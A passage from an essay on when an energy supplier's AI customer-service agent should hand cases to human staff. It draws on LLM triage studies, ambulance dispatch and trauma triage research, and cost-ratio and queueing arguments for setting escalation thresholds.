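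A language model should do better here than a list of keywords, and some evidence suggests it does. In a test described below, a simulated patient wrote of having a "sugar problem" and skipping a "shot", and all three models recognised possible diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. But when a simulated 60-year-old man with stomach pain wrote that he was going to "drink and sleep", one of the models took "drink" to mean water rather than alcohol and told him that small sips were a good idea.

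### What a script gains and where its wording fails

A script ensures that the dispatcher asks about the important cues. Several studies reviewed by Kirby and colleagues traced missed cardiac arrests to dispatchers not asking about breathing, and adding a question about regular breathing to the MPDS seizure protocol improved recognition. A script also lets people without clinical training take calls, and lets auditors check what they asked. However, following a script does not guarantee that dispatchers will recognise an arrest. In one Finnish study, dispatchers followed the protocol on consciousness and breathing in only 52% of calls, and those who followed it recognised no more arrests than those who did not.

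Cues may be missed partly because of how questions are worded. Booker, Shaw and colleagues (2018), in *'Primary care sensitive' situations that result in an ambulance attendance*, transcribed 48 British emergency calls in detail, including the pauses. In one call, a relative of a woman with chronic pain was asked, "did she faint or nearly faint?" He said not to his knowledge, but that she felt weak and dizzy. The call-taker needed a definite answer and asked again. He said no, then said she had been close. The call-taker asked whether she had *nearly* fainted, he said yes, and the ambulance was on its way.

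The question offers two alternatives, so a caller who answers "no" might be rejecting either or both. Another caller was asked whether his relative was shaking as if in a fit or as if she were cold. He replied that it could be both and that he was not a medical person. Call-takers in the study often cleared up this kind of confusion by departing from the script and asking a plain yes-or-no question.

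People also answer questions about things they do not know. In 31 of the 48 calls, the caller was not the patient. One carer, who had apparently not seen the fall she was reporting, was asked about serious bleeding and answered "not that I'm aware of". She was also asked whether the patient was completely awake, and said it would appear so. The call-taker moved on as if she had given a definite no to the first question and a definite yes to the second.

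All 48 patients had problems that a family doctor could have handled, so these calls show how clumsy wording sends ambulances to people who do not need them. The same wording could also hide a real emergency. If the woman with chronic pain had really been in danger, the call-taker could have accepted her relative's first "no" as final.

### When a model advises before it asks

An agent isn't limited by the length of a shift, so it can ask as many questions as necessary. The evidence so far is that language models often start giving advice before asking questions.

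Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, wrote four cases that open with a vague or harmless-sounding message and become alarming later. One patient first suggests food poisoning, but turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped an insulin dose. The researchers ran each case on three models. In 9 of the 12 runs, the model's first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask about urgency first, this happened in none of the 12 runs.

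The instruction changed the order of the conversation but did not get the models to ask the right question. In a second version of the food-poisoning case, a simulated patient disclosed facts only if the model asked for them. His diabetes came out in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of three with it. Once the patient volunteered that he had skipped his insulin, all three models recognized the danger, so they had missed it because they didn't ask, not because they lacked the medical knowledge. In all six runs of another case, by contrast, a car journey that pointed to a blood clot did come out.

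This test had only four cases, each run once, so it is a demonstration rather than a measurement. A larger benchmark, *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), had a similar result. *CARE-BENCH* showed 11 models what a patient had disclosed so far and classified the action that each reply recommended. When the right action was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of the replies did so, and many recommended care instead. The prompt told the models to be brief, safe and action-oriented, and the request for brevity may have led them to ask fewer questions. Companies give their service agents much the same instruction.

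The opening message seems to matter a lot. In the four-case test, a patient who began with "chest hurt" immediately got warnings and questions from all three models, while patients who began with sore legs or an upset stomach got home remedies. The supplier should therefore worry more about the customer who opens with "My bill is wrong" than the one who opens with "I think there's a gas leak".

### Cues that the model reads and does not use

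Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested what happens when the important facts arrive later. Privacy rules made real conversations between triage nurses and patients unavailable, so they used 425 that language models generated from emergency-department records and 50 that clinicians wrote. Six models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, and two sizes each of Gemma and Qwen) rated the patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5, first after the opening four turns, in which the patient states the main complaint, and again after each further quarter of the conversation.

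The researchers scored the ratings by quadratic weighted kappa. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the correct level and 0 means no better than chance, and an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. On the 425 generated conversations the six models scored as follows:

| What the model saw | Agreement, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| The complete written record | 0.592–0.701 |
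| The first four turns | 0.316–0.473 |
| The whole conversation | 0.332–0.457 |

Everything the patient said after the first four turns brought no overall improvement, and two of the models got clearly worse.

The researchers deleted some turns to see which ones the models relied on. Removing the four opening turns lowered agreement by 0.02 to 0.21 at the first rating. Removing later passages, up to half of everything after the opening, barely changed it, which is the more troubling result. The researchers conclude that the models anchor on the main complaint. But the effect of removing the opening faded to between 0.01 and 0.09 by the end of the conversation, so "anchor" is a little strong if it implies that later turns can't make up for a missing opening.

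In another experiment, models could commit to a rating or wait for more of the conversation. Three emergency clinicians did the same task on 50 of the generated conversations. The models mostly committed a quarter or half of the way through, while the clinicians tended to wait. The clinicians' agreement with the correct level ranged from 0.887 to 0.943, compared with 0.295 for the best model.

The gap may be narrower on more natural conversations. When the models rated the 50 conversations that clinicians had written, they reached 0.48 to 0.63 by the end, with wide margins of error because the set was so small. No clinicians rated that set for comparison.

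Srirag and colleagues then asked why more evidence did not help, and found that the models could identify the evidence. When shown only the later turns, Claude and GPT agreed on an average of 3.8 red flags per case in the most urgent generated cases and 1.8 in the least urgent. But as the conversation went on, the four Gemma and Qwen models assigned less and less probability to the correct level. Their average surprisal (the negative logarithm of that probability) rose by between 0.74 and 1.82, so the typical probability fell to roughly between a half and a sixth of what it had been after four turns.

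The phrase "extracts but does not integrate" combines results from two groups of models. The researchers did not measure probabilities for Claude and GPT, or count the red flags found by the other four models. The evidence of poor integration in Claude and GPT is still fairly persuasive, but it consists of their ratings not improving with more conversation.

Three obvious remedies did little to help. The main tests ran with extended reasoning switched off, but switching it on lowered all six models' agreement with the correct answer at the end of the generated conversations. A prompt that told the model to list the red flags, plan and then decide didn't help most of the models. A majority vote among the models didn't help either. They agreed with one another more than with the correct answer, so if a supplier uses a second model to check the first, both may make the same mistake.

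### Emergencies without the usual marker

Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) report a much more reassuring figure in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. They wrote up 112 psychiatric cases, from routine to emergency, and gave each to 15 chatbots. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%, confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. They never under-triaged a case below the emergency level, and 763 of their 786 errors across all levels of urgency (97%) were over-triage.

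In the 23 misses, the chatbot often recognized that the person was deteriorating badly or could no longer look after themselves, but justified waiting a day or two by citing the absence of active suicidal intent, current violence, or some other standard marker of an emergency. The absence of suicidal intent, like the absence of past cancer in a patient with back pain, is weak reassurance, and it is little evidence that a confused man who has stopped eating can safely wait.

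The chatbots also rated their own confidence as high on all 23 of these emergencies. They did so on 95.6% of all trials, so the rating carried almost no information. If the supplier had set its tripwire to fire on low stated confidence, it would have caught none of the 23. This is a serious weakness in the low-confidence cue, which had looked as if it might catch two of the supplier's five.

The two studies seem to reach different conclusions about how good language models are at triage, but they used different tasks. Weilnhammer and colleagues gave each chatbot a single message, typically of more than 500 words, that contained every fact needed for the right answer, so the chatbot never had to ask for information or revise its judgment partway through. Srirag and colleagues spread the facts over a conversation. They found that the same models did far better on the same cases when they saw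 the complete record, which supports the view that the format affected the results. Format doesn't explain the whole difference, because psychiatric and general emergencies call for different evidence and the studies used different scales.

Customers do not write 500-word case summaries to their energy supplier, so the 5.5% is closer to the best the supplier could hope for when every cue is stated than to a forecast of what its agent will miss.

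### Asking, re-scoring and leaving answers open

The supplier can begin by reading the cases it has missed and sorting them by cause. If most of the customers never mentioned the danger, the agent needs to ask about it. If they mentioned it in words the agent did not connect with danger, the agent needs better examples of how people write. If the agent's own notes record the cue, neither questions nor examples will help much.

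**The agent should ask about must-not-miss cues early.** Dispatchers check consciousness and breathing before they ask for the full story, and the agent should likewise ask about medical equipment before it discusses a debt. It should not ask every customer. If 1% of the 9,950 customers with routine cases misread the question and said yes, the supplier would get about 100 extra handoffs a week, on top of 498 false alarms. If the agent asked only when a case involved arrears, a power cut or a disconnection, and 800 routine cases a week did, the same rate of misreading would add eight. Each question should cover one thing the customer can observe and allow "I don't know" as an answer.

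Some customers will have an emergency during a case about something else. The agent cannot find these emergencies by asking questions, so it has to notice what customers mention in passing.

**An agent should re-score the whole case at each turn.** If it treats the first message as a billing query and then only updates that view, it will discount the oxygen machine in message six. But rereading the conversation is not enough. The models in the sequential study received the full conversation so far at each rating and still made little use of the later turns.

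They could find the red flags, however, so it may work better to divide the job. After every message, one step lists the cues in the conversation without judging how urgent the case is, and a fixed rule outside the model fires if any of them is on the must-not-miss list. The mention of the oxygen machine then triggers a handoff however the agent classifies the conversation. Each cue stays active until somebody resolves it, and the absence of one cue never cancels another.

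Srirag and colleagues did not test this arrangement, but their results show why the must-not-miss list has to stay short, with only cues as strong as the smell of gas. Even the least urgent generated patients averaged nearly two red flags each, so a rule that fired on any flag would hand over almost everyone.

**Vague and minimising answers should count as unresolved.** Most scripts allow only yes or no, and the carer who was not aware of any bleeding was recorded as a no. The agent needs a third value for unclear answers. In a group of 375 calls that dispatchers had already handled as cardiac arrests, 77% of the patients whose callers were unsure about their breathing were in arrest. The figure is so high partly because those calls were already alarming, but treating uncertainty as the absence of a warning sign would have been wrong in most of these cases.

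Minimising answers need the same caution, especially at second hand. ChatGPT Health, a consumer health chatbot, tended to recommend less urgent care in borderline cases when friends or relatives played the symptoms down. If the agent asks, "Can you smell gas now?", it might record the replies like this:

| Reply | Recorded as | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, by the boiler" | Present | Hand over |
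| "No, none at all" | Absent | Carry on |
| "Not really, it comes and goes" | Unresolved | Ask once more |
| "My husband says it's nothing" | Unresolved | Ask once more |
| The customer ignores the question and asks about the bill | Unresolved | Ask once more |

The second question should be simpler than the first and ask for something the customer can check, such as "Did you smell it at any time today?" If the answer is still unclear and a miss could kill someone, the agent should hand the case over rather than keep asking until it gets a no. The relative in the British call changed his answer under repeated questioning, and a customer who only wants to sort out a bill will probably do the same.

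## Setting the threshold and counting the cost of over-triage

Even after the supplier has chosen its cues and taught the agent to ask about them, many cases remain doubtful. A customer who says the smell "comes and goes" may have a leak or a blocked drain. The supplier needs to set a threshold probability, so that the agent hands over any case more likely than that to need a human. It can calculate the threshold from two prices.

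### The cost-ratio rule

Suppose a handoff costs the supplier £5 in staff time. A miss, meaning a case that needed a human but stayed with the agent, costs £500 on average. If *p* is the probability that a case needs a human, leaving it with the agent costs *p* × £500 on average, while handing it over costs £5 whatever *p* is. Handing over is therefore cheaper when

*p* > cost of a handoff / cost of a miss = 5 / 500 = 1%.

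*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule from the agent's estimate of the probability that its own decision is right. In the paper's model, the agent escalates when this estimate falls below 1 minus the cost ratio, which here is 99%. The paper proves that this threshold has a lower expected cost than any other if the estimates are accurate.

With a threshold of 1%, the agent should hand over a case even when there is almost a 99% chance that it is a false alarm. Only 8.3% of the supplier's current handoffs are necessary, which is well above 1% even though it looks wasteful.

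That average doesn't show whether the supplier should hand more cases to humans. Suppose its engineers offer a stricter setting that catches 96% of the cases that need a human but leaves alone only 85% of the others.

| One week | Current setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 96% |
| Specificity | 95% | 85% |
| Emergencies caught | 45 | 48 |
| Emergencies missed | 5 | 2 |
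| False alarms | 498 | 1,493 |
| Total handoffs | 543 | 1,541 |
| Cost of handoffs | £2,715 | £7,705 |
| Cost of misses | £2,500 | £1,000 |
| Total cost | £5,215 | £8,705 |

The stricter setting catches 3 more emergencies but adds 998 handoffs, so each extra catch costs about £1,660 and avoids a miss that would cost £500. Only 0.3% of the extra handoffs need a human, compared with 3.1% of all 1,541 handoffs. A manager who checked only the overall rate against the 1% threshold would therefore approve the change and lose £3,500 a week.

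The same test rules out two of the cues considered earlier. Handing over every case in which the agent reports low confidence might catch two of the five missed emergencies, but it would also hand over about 945 more routine cases, at roughly £2,370 per catch. Using customer anger as a cue would catch one, for about £7,000. About 2% of low-confidence cases need a human, which is above the threshold, but the tripwire already catches most of those that do. The check before cutting off a supply causes at most 40 handoffs a week, costing £200, so it pays for itself if it prevents one miss every two and a half weeks.

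All of this depends on the £500 cost of a miss, which is the hardest number to estimate. The next table gives the weekly cost of four policies as that number varies.

| Cost of a miss | No tripwire | Current setting | Stricter setting | Hand over everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | £2,500 | £2,965 | £7,805 | £50,000 |
| £500 | £25,000 | £5,215 | £8,705 | £50,000 |
| £5,000 | £250,000 | £27,715 | £17,705 | £50,000 |
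| £50,000 | £2,500,000 | £252,715 | £107,705 | £50,000 |

The current setting is the cheapest if a miss costs between about £60 and £1,660. The stricter one is the cheapest from there up to about £21,000, and above that, handing over everything is the cheapest. So the supplier needs only enough agreement to place the cost of a miss in one of these ranges, not a precise figure.

### Calibration and what the handoff achieves

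The rule assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that one in a hundred of the cases rated at 1% needs a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the estimates raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. Even a small bias matters at a 1% threshold, because an agent that rates every case one percentage point too low will hand over only cases whose true probability is above 2%. The models in their experiments were off by much more than that, and overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition.

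The supplier can use the probabilities it calculated from past cases, such as the 47% for a reported smell of gas, instead of the model's estimates.

The rule also assumes that a handoff averts the harm. If staff put things right in only half of the emergencies they receive, a handoff is worth half as much and the threshold doubles to 2%. In general, if *e* is the share of harm that a handoff averts, the agent should hand over when

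*p* > cost of a handoff / (*e* × cost of a miss).

So a supplier with a poor human service should hand over fewer cases, though improving the service would usually be better.

### False alarms hold up the real ones

The £5 price assumes that somebody is free to take the case. Suppose instead that one adviser takes handoffs day and night in the order they arrive, spending six minutes on each on average. The current setting keeps the adviser busy for 32% of the week and the stricter one for 92%. If handoffs arrive at random and vary in length, a standard result in queueing theory gives the average wait as

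handling time × *u* / (1 − *u*),

where *u* is the share of time the adviser is busy. The wait is about 3 minutes under the current setting and about 67 minutes under the stricter one. The number of handoffs has not quite tripled, but the wait is more than twenty times as long.

The stricter setting still catches three more emergencies, but the 45 that the current setting would also have caught, including some gas leaks, now wait an hour longer. If the delay lets the harm happen in more than 3 of the 48 cases caught, or one in sixteen, the stricter setting prevents less harm than the current one, even if handoffs have no other drawbacks.

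A second adviser would bring the wait below two minutes. The stricter setting would then mean paying for another adviser round the clock, which may cost far more than £5 per extra handoff. Sorting the queue by urgency costs less and protects the customer who reports a smell of gas. It does little for the three additional emergencies, which the current setting missed because they lacked a strong cue, so they would probably go to the back. The adviser would also see 31 false alarms for each real case, up from 11, and may start giving all of them less attention.

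Ambulance services face the same limit. Nicoletta and colleagues warn that over-triage raises the risk of having no ambulance free. During the Covid-19 pandemic, several British ambulance services revised the checklists that crews use to identify severely injured patients, to keep major trauma centres' emergency departments from being overwhelmed. *‘Endless variation on a theme’*, a comparison of such checklists, reports that the services kept using the revised versions afterwards.

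### What an extra catch cost in Quebec

Nicoletta and colleagues' study of ambulance calls around Quebec City is large enough to show how quickly over-triage rises as a dispatch system catches more urgent patients. It covers 96,099 dispatches between mid-July and mid-December of 2021, 2022 and 2023. The province uses the MPDS codes but sorts them into its own priority levels, from P0 (an immediate threat to life, such as a cardiac arrest) through P1, P3 and P4 to P7 (not urgent). P0, P1 and P3 count as urgent. As before, a patient is considered to have needed an urgent response if the paramedics decided to hurry to hospital.

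Overall sensitivity was 94.5% and specificity was 25.0%. The study's over-triage rate of 75.7% is again the share of alarms that were false. The abstract wrongly lists 61.8% of dispatches as urgent, when the counts in the tables give 79%. The figures below come from the tables.

Because the province has five levels, the counts show what would happen if it drew the line for an urgent response somewhere else.

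| Levels treated as urgent | Urgent patients caught | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Extra false alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 only | 1,453 | 1,517 | 7% | 98% | 1 |
| P0 and P1 | 13,258 | 25,990 | 68% | 66% | 2 |
| P0, P1 and P3 (the actual line) | 18,405 | 57,484 | 94% | 25% | 6 |
| All but P7 | 18,961 | 65,807 | 97% | 14% | 15 |
| Everyone | 19,487 | 76,612 | 100% | 0% | 21 |

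The cost-ratio rule also works in reverse, giving the ratio that an existing threshold implies. In Quebec, 14.1% of P3 patients and 6.3% of P4 patients needed urgent transport. The province draws the line between these two groups, so it acts as if missing an urgent patient were between 7 and 16 times as bad as sending an urgent ambulance. That range is approximate because crews on P3 calls may decide for themselves whether to use lights and siren.

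In June 2023 a provincial committee changed the priority of 126 codes, raising 102 and lowering 24. The change affected 6,263 of that year's calls in the study. Sensitivity and specificity moved as follows:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 93.3% | 94.4% | 95.5% |
| Specificity | 27.4% | 25.6% | 22.6% |

About 20% of the patients in the study needed an urgent response. In 10,000 dispatches with that mix, the change from 2021 to 2023 would mean about 45 more urgent cases caught and 380 more false alarms, or between eight and nine false alarms per extra catch. But half of the gain in sensitivity came between 2021 and 2022, before the committee changed anything. Comparing 2023 with 2022 alone gives about 22 more catches and 240 more false alarms, or eleven per extra catch. Both estimates are rough, because a small chance change in sensitivity would alter them considerably.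 Either way, each extra catch came with far more false alarms than the system's overall average of about three.

Nurses in Quebec telephone some P4 and P7 callers to find them an alternative to an ambulance, and Nicoletta and colleagues estimate that raising the codes also removed about 622 calls from those the nurses could handle this way. They suggest that the province review the changes. Whether the committee was wrong depends on how bad missing an urgent patient is compared with sending an unnecessary urgent dispatch, which neither the committee nor the study states. The change led to around ten extra dispatches for each urgent patient caught, so it was worthwhile if a miss is more than about ten times as bad.

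### Where the errors fall

Two European services provide a comparison. Dami and colleagues studied a year of dispatches in the Swiss canton of Vaud. *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers* (Salminen, Kaartinen and colleagues, 2023) covers one month around Tampere in Finland, where software generates the priority from the caller's answers.

| | Quebec City area | Vaud | Tampere |
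|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatches | 96,099 | 27,886 | 6,416 |
| Share needing an urgent response | 20% | 14% | 13% |
| Sensitivity | 94% | 86% | 85% |
| Specificity | 25% | 48% | 71% |
| False-alarm share | 76% | 78% | 71% |

Tampere and Quebec had nearly the same share of false alarms, although Tampere avoided sending an urgent response to 71% of the patients who did not need one and Quebec to only 25%. Much of that difference doesn't show up in the false-alarm shares because Quebec had a higher base rate of urgent cases and higher sensitivity. Dami and colleagues call the 78% false-alarm share in their own study unacceptable. They report under-triage of only 4.6%, but that is the share of non-urgent dispatches that should have been urgent. Of the 3,977 patients in Vaud who were seriously ill or injured, 561 (14%) got the slower response.

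The Swiss crews scored severity on an eight-level scale, while the Finnish researchers looked at how urgently the crew drove to hospital and what treatment the patient received. Dami and colleagues say that such differences make it impossible to rank dispatch systems, so the table does not show that Tampere has the best dispatchers.

Differences between complaints within one service are more informative. In Tampere, only 4 of the 48 urgent dispatches for cardiac arrest were false alarms, compared with 411 of 516 for chest pain. Calls in the category "unspecific symptoms", which despite its name means that the caller is not with the patient or cannot reach them, can only be dispatched as urgent. All 75 of these calls got lights and siren, and 66 of the patients did not need it. The remaining 12% did, almost exactly the same share as among all calls, so patients in this category were no more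 likely to need an urgent response than the average caller. Psychiatric calls had no urgent option, so the service under-triaged all 19 psychiatric patients who needed an urgent response.

Most of the missed patients had vague complaints. In Vaud, 469 of the 561 misses came under "undefined problem". In Quebec, "sick person" and falls accounted for 683 of the 1,082 misses. Nicoletta and colleagues' list of the complaints with the worst under-triage includes neither, because they divided the misses by the number of non-urgent dispatches. The list does include heart problems, where the service missed 10 of the 568 patients who needed an urgent response, compared with 429 of 1,375 under "sick person". A service that used the list to decide where to be more cautious would overlook the two complaints that account for most of the misses. The supplier's equivalent of "sick person" is probably the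 general billing query.

Over-triage can be just as concentrated. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®*, a study at a Swiss trauma centre, calculated what would happen if the hospital stopped calling its trauma team for every car or truck passenger in an accident. It would avoid 257 false alarms and miss 8 additional severely injured patients, or 32 false alarms avoided per miss. Lowering the cutoff for calling the team from below 14 to below 9 on the Glasgow Coma Scale (which measures consciousness from 3 to 15) would avoid only three false alarms per miss. A supplier with too many handoffs should therefore look for a rule like the passenger one, which causes many false alarms for each real case it catches, before it raises the threshold for everything.

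### Error rates that medicine sets in advance

American trauma surgeons have published how much triage error they will accept. They long aimed to send no more than about 5% of severely injured patients to the wrong kind of hospital, and accepted over-triage of up to 50% in return. In 2014 they tightened the limit on over-triage to between 25% and 35%. The current edition of the American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022), revised in July 2025, requires trauma centres to audit their over- and under-triage rates but attaches no number to that requirement. A new edition, released in October 2026, takes effect in October 2027.

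Researchers still use limits of 5% for under-triage and 35% for over-triage as the standard. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* also cites a Dutch under-triage limit of 10%. It reports that no inclusive trauma system in the world (one that gives every hospital a role) meets either under-triage limit while keeping over-triage acceptable.

The best triage criteria in a recent English test fell well short of the surgeons' target of 95% sensitivity with 65–75% specificity. Fuller, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)*, applied 22 sets of criteria to the ambulance records of 2,607 injured patients. Four sets offered the best trade-offs, and the most sensitive of these had a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 76%. As sensitivity rose, each extra catch again brought more false alarms. If about 3.1% of injured patients have major trauma,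 as in the regions studied, moving from the specific version of the study's own criteria (37% sensitivity and 95% specificity) to the balanced version (58% and 87%) adds about 12 false alarms for each extra catch. Moving from the balanced version to the sensitive one adds about 25.

Fuller and colleagues compare the criteria by net benefit, which puts catches and false alarms on one scale. If *t* is the threshold probability, then

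net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) × *t* / (1 − *t*).

The last factor is another form of the cost-ratio rule, because it converts false alarms into the number of catches they cancel out. At the supplier's 1% threshold, 99 false alarms cancel one catch. The current setting has a net benefit of 40 catches a week and the stricter setting has 33, which gives the same ranking as the calculation in pounds. An auditor may find it easier to agree that one catch is worth 99 false alarms than to agree on the price of a miss.

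*An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries* (Pollard, Fuller and colleagues, 2022) did put a price on the health benefits of triage. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides which treatments are worth paying for in England, usually accepts £20,000 to £30,000 for each quality-adjusted life year, or QALY (a year of life in full health). Near the bottom of that range, the best triage criteria had a sensitivity of 28.4% and a specificity of 88.6%. Near the top, the best criteria had a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 62.8%. Raising the price per QALY by half therefore roughly tripled the best sensitivity, though it was still below the surgeons' 95%. The result also depended heavily on what a trauma centre admission costs and on whether moderately injured patients benefit from one.

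Money can also be spent on distinguishing cases more accurately. *Optimal approach to improving trauma triage decisions*, an American model, estimated that improving doctors' ability to tell severe injuries from others would cost about $63,000 per QALY. Also making doctors more willing to transfer patients would cost about $105,000 for each additional QALY, because more patients with minor injuries would go to trauma centres too. This gives the supplier a reason to work on better questions and cues before accepting a thousand more handoffs.

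The clearest medical example of a stated threshold comes from NICE's 2015 guideline on suspected cancer, which based most of its urgent referral advice for adults on a 3% risk of cancer. By the cost-ratio rule, this threshold implies that a delayed diagnosis is about 33 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. NICE accepted lower risks for children but didn't set a number. Among the back-pain patients described earlier, a 3% threshold would justify urgent action for a history of cancer (9.3%) but not for age over 50 (1.7%) or failure to improve (2.0%). If guideline writers had started from a number like this, their list of red flags would have been much shorter.

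Such openness is not universal, even in medicine. *Major Trauma Triage Tool Study (MATTS) expert consensus-derived injury assessment tool* notes that earlier English trauma criteria did not specify which injuries they were meant to find or the intended balance of errors. An auditor cannot tell whether such criteria are working as intended.

### Putting a price on over-triage

The best-known estimate of the cost of over-triage comes from *The Cost Of Overtriage* (Newgard, Staudenmayer and colleagues, 2013), which covered 301,214 injured patients taken by ambulance to 122 hospitals in seven regions of the western United States. After adjusting for injury severity, care in a top-level trauma centre cost $5,590 more per patient than in an ordinary hospital. The national triage criteria classed 248,342 of the patients as low-risk, but 85,155 of these went to a major trauma centre anyway. Sending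 them all to ordinary hospitals could have saved up to $136.7 million a year, or about $4,800 per patient.

The $136.7 million in savings covers low-risk patients who had not met the criteria and mostly went to trauma centres because they asked to or because the centre was close. The criteria picked out another 52,872 patients, of whom 7,209 had serious injuries, so they produced about 45,700 false alarms. Newgard and colleagues left these out of the savings because nobody could have avoided all of them. The supplier's equivalent of the savings figure would be the cost of customers who insist on speaking to a person when no tripwire has fired, which it should record separately.

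A Canadian study, *Costs of Transfer From Nontrauma to Trauma Centers*, found a much smaller difference. Patients with minor injuries cost 6.5% more over 30 days when an ordinary hospital transferred them to a trauma centre than when it admitted them. The researchers attribute the gap between the studies partly to different assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. They assumed that the ordinary hospital would have admitted the patient, which is already expensive.

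The £5 for a handoff needs the same care, because it should be the extra cost compared with leaving the case to the agent. If a customer would have phoned the next day anyway, handing over the first message adds very little to the supplier's costs.

### Harms that people refuse to price

Many people will object to treating a customer on a ventilator as a £500 loss, and to a company working out whether her safety is worth a £5 handoff. A practical objection is that an average price covers very different cases. If the supplier valued a death at £2 million, an average of £500 would mean that at most one miss in 4,000 was fatal. That might be true of disputed bills in a dead relative's name, but it is hard to believe of gas leaks.

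Every threshold, including Quebec's, implies a limit on how many unnecessary escalations are acceptable to catch one more emergency, even if nobody states that limit. Having no limit leads to the last column of the earlier table, where humans handle all 10,000 cases. That would be a coherent decision, but it would mean not using an agent. It would also overwhelm the advisers, so the customer with the gas leak would wait behind thousands of customers submitting meter readings.

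A better reply is to exempt a few cues from the calculation. For the most urgent call-out of a trauma team, the American College of Surgeons requires every centre to use the same eight criteria, including a blood pressure below 90 in an adult and a gunshot wound to the neck, chest or abdomen. Staff call the team for such a wound without estimating a probability. Centres may add criteria of their own. The last of the eight is the emergency physician's discretion, which allows the physician to call the team for a patient who meets none of the others.

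The supplier could do the same for a reported smell of gas, a threat to powered medical equipment, talk of suicide and any disconnection. The gas rule causes 38 handoffs a week and catches 18 emergencies, at about £11 each, so it would pass the cost test anyway. The fixed rule matters more for disconnections, where the supplier would otherwise have to guess.

The eight criteria produce a tolerable number of false alarms because they are narrow and rarely met, but fixed rules for broad categories produce too many. Quebec sent an urgent ambulance to all 11,183 patients with chest pain, and 7,790 of them turned out to be stable. In Vaud, the police had long required a lights-and-siren response, for security reasons, whenever someone fell ill in a public place. That rule produced 2,847 false alarms in a year, nearly a quarter of the total, and the canton dropped it in 2012. If an energy supplier's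 agent escalated every message containing the word "gas", rather than only reports of a gas smell, it would hand over everyone with a question about a gas bill.

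## Whether fixed rules or the agent's own judgement should decide

Suppose a customer writes to her gas supplier that her kitchen smelled of gas last week, an engineer has fixed the leak, and she wants a refund for the days without heating. Under a fixed rule about gas smells, the agent would escalate her case. An agent free to use its own judgement would probably process the refund, and would usually be right. The supplier has to decide in advance whether the rule or the agent's judgement prevails.

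The supplier could put the tripwire in software outside the model, so that it fires on stated conditions regardless of the model's judgement. Or the supplier could leave the decision to the model, with instructions on when to stop. A supplier that uses both also has to specify whether either can overrule the other.

The best argument for a fixed rule is that staff can read it, test it and expect it to work the same way after the supplier changes models. It also helps with the weakness described earlier, since models can list the red flags in a conversation and still misjudge how urgent it is. But a rule covers only what somebody foresaw and could state precisely. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a human annotator judged whether a fixed procedure could settle the conduct rules of FINRA, the American broker regulator, without interpretation. Only 20 of 53 rules qualified, compared with 153 of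 231 narrower conditions. "The agent is about to cut off a supply" makes a good fixed rule, but "the customer is vulnerable" does not, because it needs interpretation.

An agent using its own judgement can notice combinations of facts that nobody listed. A customer who asks for a payment plan in January might mention a newborn baby and, two messages later, a boiler that stopped working on Sunday. Neither fact is on the supplier's list of reasons to escalate, but a sensible person would want a colleague to ring her.

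Designers can combine fixed rules with the agent's judgement in different ways. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent escalates if its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a set limit. Any one of these conditions is enough, so even a confident agent has to stop before an irreversible action. In the customer-service system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), signals from the conversation can trigger a proposed handoff, which is then allowed or blocked by a fixed policy that keeps count of earlier clarifications and requests for a human.

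### What dispatch centres found

Two Swedish dispatch protocols differ in how much they leave to the call-taker's judgement. With the Medical Index, the call-taker works out what is wrong and assigns one of three priorities. RETTS-A, a prototype with four priorities, grades the patient's vital signs and symptoms separately, and the most urgent grade sets the priority. In *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy* (Torlén, Kurland and colleagues, 2017), 53 call-takers handled 1,293 simulated calls. Actors played the callers from scripts based on real recordings, and eight experts had agreed on the right priority for each script.

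| | Medical Index | RETTS-A |
|---|---|---|
| Correct priority | 55% | 48% |
| Priority too low | 6% | 23% |
| Priority too high | 38% | 29% |
| Sensitivity for the top priority | 83% | 54% |
| Specificity for the top priority | 59% | 84% |

RETTS-A, the more mechanical protocol, did worse, but the comparison favoured the Medical Index. All the call-takers had trained on the Medical Index, and none had worked with RETTS-A, for which they got some reading material and a 30-minute lesson. RETTS-A also has one more priority level, which leaves more room for error. Merging its top two levels raised its share of correct priorities to 66%, ahead of the Medical Index. That doesn't mean much either, because the reported rates imply that about 69% of the calls belonged in the merged level, so a call-taker who put every call there would have scored higher.

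The study therefore provides little evidence on whether rules or judgement work better, but it shows that the number of levels can easily change which one scores higher. The supplier can avoid this problem by scoring its tripwires only on whether the right cases reach a person.

*A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* (Torlén Wennlund, Kurland and colleagues, 2022) compares calls that Swedish dispatchers, who need no medical training, assessed alone with calls where they asked a nurse for help and the nurse became responsible for the priority. Judged against the ambulance crew's assessment, dispatchers working alone had a sensitivity of 54.6% for the most urgent patients and a specificity of 67.3%. With a nurse, sensitivity was 29.6% and specificity was 84.8%.

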